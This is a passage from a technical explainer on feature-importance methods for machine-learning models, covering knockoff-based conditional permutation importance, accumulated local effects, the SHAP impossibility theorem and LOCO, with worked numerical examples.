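Generating the substitutes is the hard part. CPI uses knockoffs, which must meet a stricter condition: swapping any set of inputs with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all inputs and knockoffs unchanged. The standard method for generating knockoffs assumes that all inputs are normally distributed, so it treats one-hot columns as continuous numbers.

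Blesch, Watson and Wright (2022), in *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data*, combined CPI with sequential knockoffs, which handle each type of input separately. The algorithm goes through the inputs in order:

1. If the input is continuous, predict it with a penalised linear regression from all the other inputs and the knockoffs generated so far. Draw the knockoff from a normal distribution around the prediction.
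2. If the input is categorical, estimate the probability of each category with a penalised logistic regression on the same predictors, and draw a category.

This approach assumes that the inputs depend on one another roughly linearly and that every category occurs often enough to estimate its probability. The order of the inputs can affect the result in small samples.

They tested the method on four inputs, two normally distributed and two with ten categories each. One input of each type affected the outcome directly, and the other two were related to the outcome only through those inputs. With sequential knockoffs and a random forest, the test detected the relevant categorical input about 90% of the time with 2,000 rows. Even with 7,000 rows, normal knockoffs detected it only about 50% of the time and knockoffs from a neural network about 70%. All three methods falsely flagged the irrelevant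 categorical input at close to the intended 5% rate, so treating categories as numbers caused missed effects rather than false alarms. When the categorical inputs had two categories instead of ten, all three methods had high power.

A second simulation had six relevant inputs, each correlated with one irrelevant input of the same type. As the sample grew, CPI and LOCO came close to ranking all six relevant inputs at the top, while permutation importance and SAGE levelled off at worse rankings. Permutation importance shuffles an input without regard to the others. SAGE, a Shapley-based measure of each input's contribution to accuracy, in practice also fills in absent inputs without regard to the known ones.

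### Forests that generate the substitutes

Blesch, Koenen and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests*, replaced the regressions with a forest that learns the distribution of the inputs. The algorithm shuffles each column separately and trains a random forest to tell real rows from shuffled ones. It then generates new rows from the forest's leaves, trains another forest to tell those from real rows, and repeats until the forest does no better than guessing. The inputs should then be nearly independent within each leaf, so a simple distribution for each input is enough. To draw an input given some of the others, the algorithm gives more weight to the leaves that fit the known values. It handles categories directly and doesn't need retraining when the analyst changes which inputs count as known.

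The main setting is the forest's minimum leaf size. Very small leaves contain little variety, so the substitutes stay close to the real values and the test misses effects. Large leaves capture less of the dependence between inputs, so the test gives slightly too many false positives and the score moves towards ordinary permutation importance. With at least 20 rows per leaf and ten correlated, normally distributed inputs, the false-positive rate was 5%, as intended.

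On the earlier four-input test with ten-level categories, the forests performed about as well as sequential knockoffs. Averaging over 20 substitutes per case instead of one improved both methods, especially in small samples, and the forests generated the 20 much faster. But the t-test treats the estimated distribution as correct, so its p-values don't account for the error from fitting the forest.

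*Novel Knockoff Generation and Importance Measures with Heterogeneous Data via Conditional Residuals* (Mason and Fei, 2025) also uses forests, but to select inputs from a large table. A random forest predicts each numeric input from all the other inputs. The algorithm then generates a knockoff of the residual (the part the forest did not predict) and adds it to the prediction. For a categorical input, the algorithm draws a category from the probabilities the forest estimates.

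They then train a model on the real inputs and the knockoffs together, and keep the inputs that matter clearly more than their own knockoffs. They measure the importance of a numeric input by the average absolute slope of the output, and that of a categorical input by the gap between the highest and lowest predictions across its levels. These two measures are not comparable, since switching a numeric input from metres to centimetres divides its slope by 100. Comparing each input with its own knockoff partly avoids this problem.

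The aim is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of irrelevant inputs among those selected. The main simulation had a target rate of 20% and used 1,024 rows, with 96 numeric inputs and 32 categorical inputs of two or three levels. Five inputs of each type affected the outcome. Standard normal knockoffs worked very well for linear outcomes. For nonlinear outcomes they were too conservative, and the forest methods found more of the relevant inputs.

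Mason and Fei recommend the version that generates residuals with a generative adversarial network, a type of neural network, but it repeatedly exceeded the target error rate in their second test. That test used real DNA data from 5,562 mouse samples, with 737 numeric inputs plus sex and tissue type, and simulated linear outcomes. The version with normally distributed residuals stayed below the target rate and found more relevant inputs than the standard method. When the simulated outcomes were nonlinear, the forest methods found few of the relevant inputs.

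### How does the output change along one input?

A partial dependence plot sets an input to the same value in every row, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. When inputs are correlated, many of the resulting rows are off-support. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid most of this extrapolation. The ALE curve of input j adds up the average slope among cases that actually have each value:

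$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(x)=\int_{z_0}^{x}\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\,\middle|\,X_j=z\right]dz-C$$

The constant C makes the curve average zero. In practice, the software divides the input's range into intervals. For every row in an interval, it predicts the output at both ends of the interval, keeping the row's other inputs unchanged. It averages the differences between the two predictions within each interval, then adds up the averages from left to right. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), for example, uses 20 intervals based on quantiles.

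Suppose a model predicts a house's price, in thousands, as its floor area times its number of rooms. Of the four houses in the data, those of 50 and 70 square metres have two rooms, and those of 90 and 110 have four.

| Interval | Rooms | Price at the lower end | Price at the upper end | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 80 m² | 2 | 80 | 160 | 80 |
| 80 to 120 m² | 4 | 320 | 480 | 160 |

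The curve rises by 80 and then by 160. Subtracting its average over the four houses gives values of −100 at 40 square metres, −20 at 80 and +140 at 120. Partial dependence would rise by 120 in each interval, because it also averages over four-room houses of 40 square metres.

Comparing the predictions for real houses would mislead in a different way. The predicted price rises by 220 between the houses of 70 and 90 square metres, but much of that comes from the two extra rooms. ALE attributes only 60 to floor area.

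xmlx-io's *Feature Influence* warns that ALE may not match the coefficients of a linear model. The house model shows one way this can happen: a regression with a single coefficient of 1 on area × rooms has an ALE slope of 2 for small houses and 4 for large ones.

To rank inputs, the analyst must reduce each curve to a single number. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) uses the change from the input's 10th to its 90th percentile, which would miss a U-shaped effect that starts and ends at the same height. The R package ale, described on R-universe, averages the absolute deviations of the curve by default. In the clinic example, this average gives 1.60, 0.80 and 0.67, the same as marginal SHAP, because the model is additive. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) also bases a ranking on ALE, on the grounds that marginal and conditional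 measures both have serious problems when inputs are highly correlated.

ALE reduces extrapolation but doesn't always eliminate it. At a correlation of 0.95, the typical spread of x₁ among rows with the same x₂ is 0.31. With 1,000 rows and 20 equally filled intervals, the top interval runs from about 1.6 to 3.2, so moving a row from one end to the other can create a very unlikely combination. Narrower intervals reduce this problem but contain fewer rows, which makes the averages noisier. If two inputs are exact copies, no interval is narrow enough to prevent extrapolation. In that case, the earlier model 11x₁ − 10x₂ has an ALE slope of 11 for x₁, even though it gives the same output as x₁ on all real rows.

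ALE also has a problem with unordered categories, because it adds up differences between neighbouring values. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) notes that categories usually have no natural order. The order chosen can change the result. Suppose a model returns x in region B and 0 in regions A and C. The data have one row per region, with x = 1 in A, 5 in B and 9 in C. In the order A, B, C, the step from A to B averages x over the rows in A and B, which gives +3. The step from B to C gives −7. Region C therefore appears 4 points below A, although the model treats them identically. In the order A, C, B, the difference between A and C is zero.

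By default, the ale package orders categories by their factor levels, which R sorts alphabetically unless the user changes them. An analyst who reports ALE for a categorical input should therefore try several orders or compare the predictions for each category directly.

### What would change this prediction?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a rich enough class of models, using SHAP values to judge whether a higher income would raise a rejected applicant's score can be no better than guessing. Many people use SHAP values for this purpose.

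The theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the reference, which is the efficiency axiom. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own function. Marginal SHAP is both complete and linear.

A model with one input shows the idea of the proof. The case to explain has x = 0, and the background contains −2, 0 and 2 equally often. The outputs of two models, connected by straight lines, are:

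| x | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Model B | −2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

As x increases near zero, model A's output rises and model B's falls. Both models have an average background output of −1, so x has a SHAP value of 0 − (−1) = +1 in both. That value therefore doesn't show whether increasing x raises or lowers the output. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two kinds of local behaviour and any SHAP value, because a model's outputs far from the case can be adjusted to produce the required average.

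The theorem says that for any rule based on these attributions,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

If a rule has at least an 80% chance of detecting any model whose output rises near the case, it will also label some models whose output falls there as rising, with a probability of 80% or arbitrarily close to it. Ignoring the model and answering "rising" 80% of the time would do just as well.

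The theorem requires the input to be continuous near the explained case and some of the background to lie outside the neighbourhood being studied. The class of models must also be able to combine any local behaviour of interest with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as moderately large neural networks can. Linear models are too simple to qualify. Tree models don't strictly meet the condition because their outputs change in steps, but a similar construction works for them. The proof covers only marginal SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but leave it to future work.

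The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show how often SHAP values are misleading for models trained in practice. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets. They moved each non-categorical input up and down by as much as 10% of its range, and checked whether SHAP values could predict the direction and size of the change in output. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods based only on the model's behaviour near the case being explained, such as its gradient, sometimes did much better.

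This failure comes partly from how the test used SHAP values. It treated a large positive value as a sign that increasing the input raises the output, which can be wrong even for a linear model, as with salt in the blood-pressure example. Dividing each SHAP value by the input's distance from its background mean would have been fairer, though the theorem applies to any such adjustment.

The alternative is to change the input and run the model again. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of the input, and the analyst wants to detect a change of at least ε within a distance δ. Bilodeau and colleagues propose n random queries in that range. The test reports an effect only if it finds one, so it never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

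$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of queries needed grows quickly when several inputs can change together, and ten inputs need roughly 20,000 for a similar result. A categorical input is easier because the analyst can try every category.

When inputs are dependent, the analyst also has to decide which changes are realistic. Suppose a patient at clinic A has x₁ = x₂ = 1 and a prediction of 2. Lowering x₁ to 0 while leaving x₂ at 1 reduces the prediction by 2, but that value of x₁ is about three standard deviations from what is usual for someone with x₂ = 1. If x₁ causes x₂, then x₂ would also fall by 0.95, and the prediction would drop by 2.95. Both results are exact for the model, but choosing between them requires causal knowledge.

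### The clinic example under every method

The table compares the scores for the clinic example. Units differ between methods, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Conditional SHAP | 1.28 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| LOCO | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Decorrelated LOCO | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| CPI, with an independent substitute | 0.78 | 0.20 | 1.33 |
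| ALE, average absolute deviation | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Direct query, one realistic change | 0.62 | 0.31 | up to 2 |

The direct queries change x₁ and x₂ by 0.31 each, which is the typical spread of either one when the other is known, and change the patient's clinic from A to another clinic.

Clinic ranks first under LOCO, CPI and direct queries, and last under the other four. Those three methods measure the effect of an input while the others stay in place, and x₁ varies little once x₂ is known. Conditional SHAP also accounts for the dependence, but it splits the credit for shared information between x₁ and x₂.

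### When should a near-copy get no credit?

At a correlation of 0.999, the LOCO scores of x₁ and x₂ would fall to 0.008 and 0.002. Each input is almost useless if the model has the other. But removing both would raise the squared error by about 9, so an analyst who deleted every input with a low score would ruin the model. Inputs should therefore be removed one at a time, with new scores after each removal. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with one input, adding the inputs most correlated with it one by one, and calculating LOCO for the growing group. A sharp rise shows that the first input scored low because others could replace it. (Group values serve a similar purpose for SHAP.)

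Blesch and colleagues found the same pattern in the prices of 4,463 round diamonds. Permutation importance and SAGE gave high scores to length, width, depth and weight in carats. LOCO and CPI assigned almost no importance to the three measurements and ranked weight, colour and clarity highest. The weight of a round diamond is roughly length × width × depth × 0.0061, so the measurements add little information once the weight is known.

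By the same logic, the measurements almost determine the weight, so weight could also have scored close to zero. It may have scored higher because buyers pay extra for round numbers such as one carat, or because it is easier to fit a forest to one column than to the product of three. Small details like these can therefore determine which of two near-copies gets a high conditional score and which gets a low one.

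A score near zero is right for a jeweller who already weighs every stone and is deciding whether to measure it too. It is also right for a researcher looking for direct relationships. If a third variable causes both an input and the outcome, the input may predict the outcome well on its own but should get no credit once the third variable is known.

LOCO gives the wrong answer in a fairness audit. If another column reveals a person's sex, removing the sex column may hardly affect accuracy, so its LOCO score will be close to zero even if the model treats men and women very differently. LOCO also gives the wrong answer for someone who can take only one measurement and wants to know which is the most informative on its own.

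Analysts can condition on some of the other inputs rather than all or none. Blesch and colleagues used adversarial forests to explain a model of hourly bike rentals. Temperature was one of the two most important inputs under permutation importance. Its score fell sharply when the substitute values were conditional on the season alone, and further when they were also conditional on the hour. The importance of working days hardly changed even when the substitutes were conditional on every other input, since the weather and the time of day don't determine whether a day is a holiday. The choice of inputs to condition on needs care, however, because conditioning on a common effect of an input and the outcome causes collider bias, as in the breakfast example.
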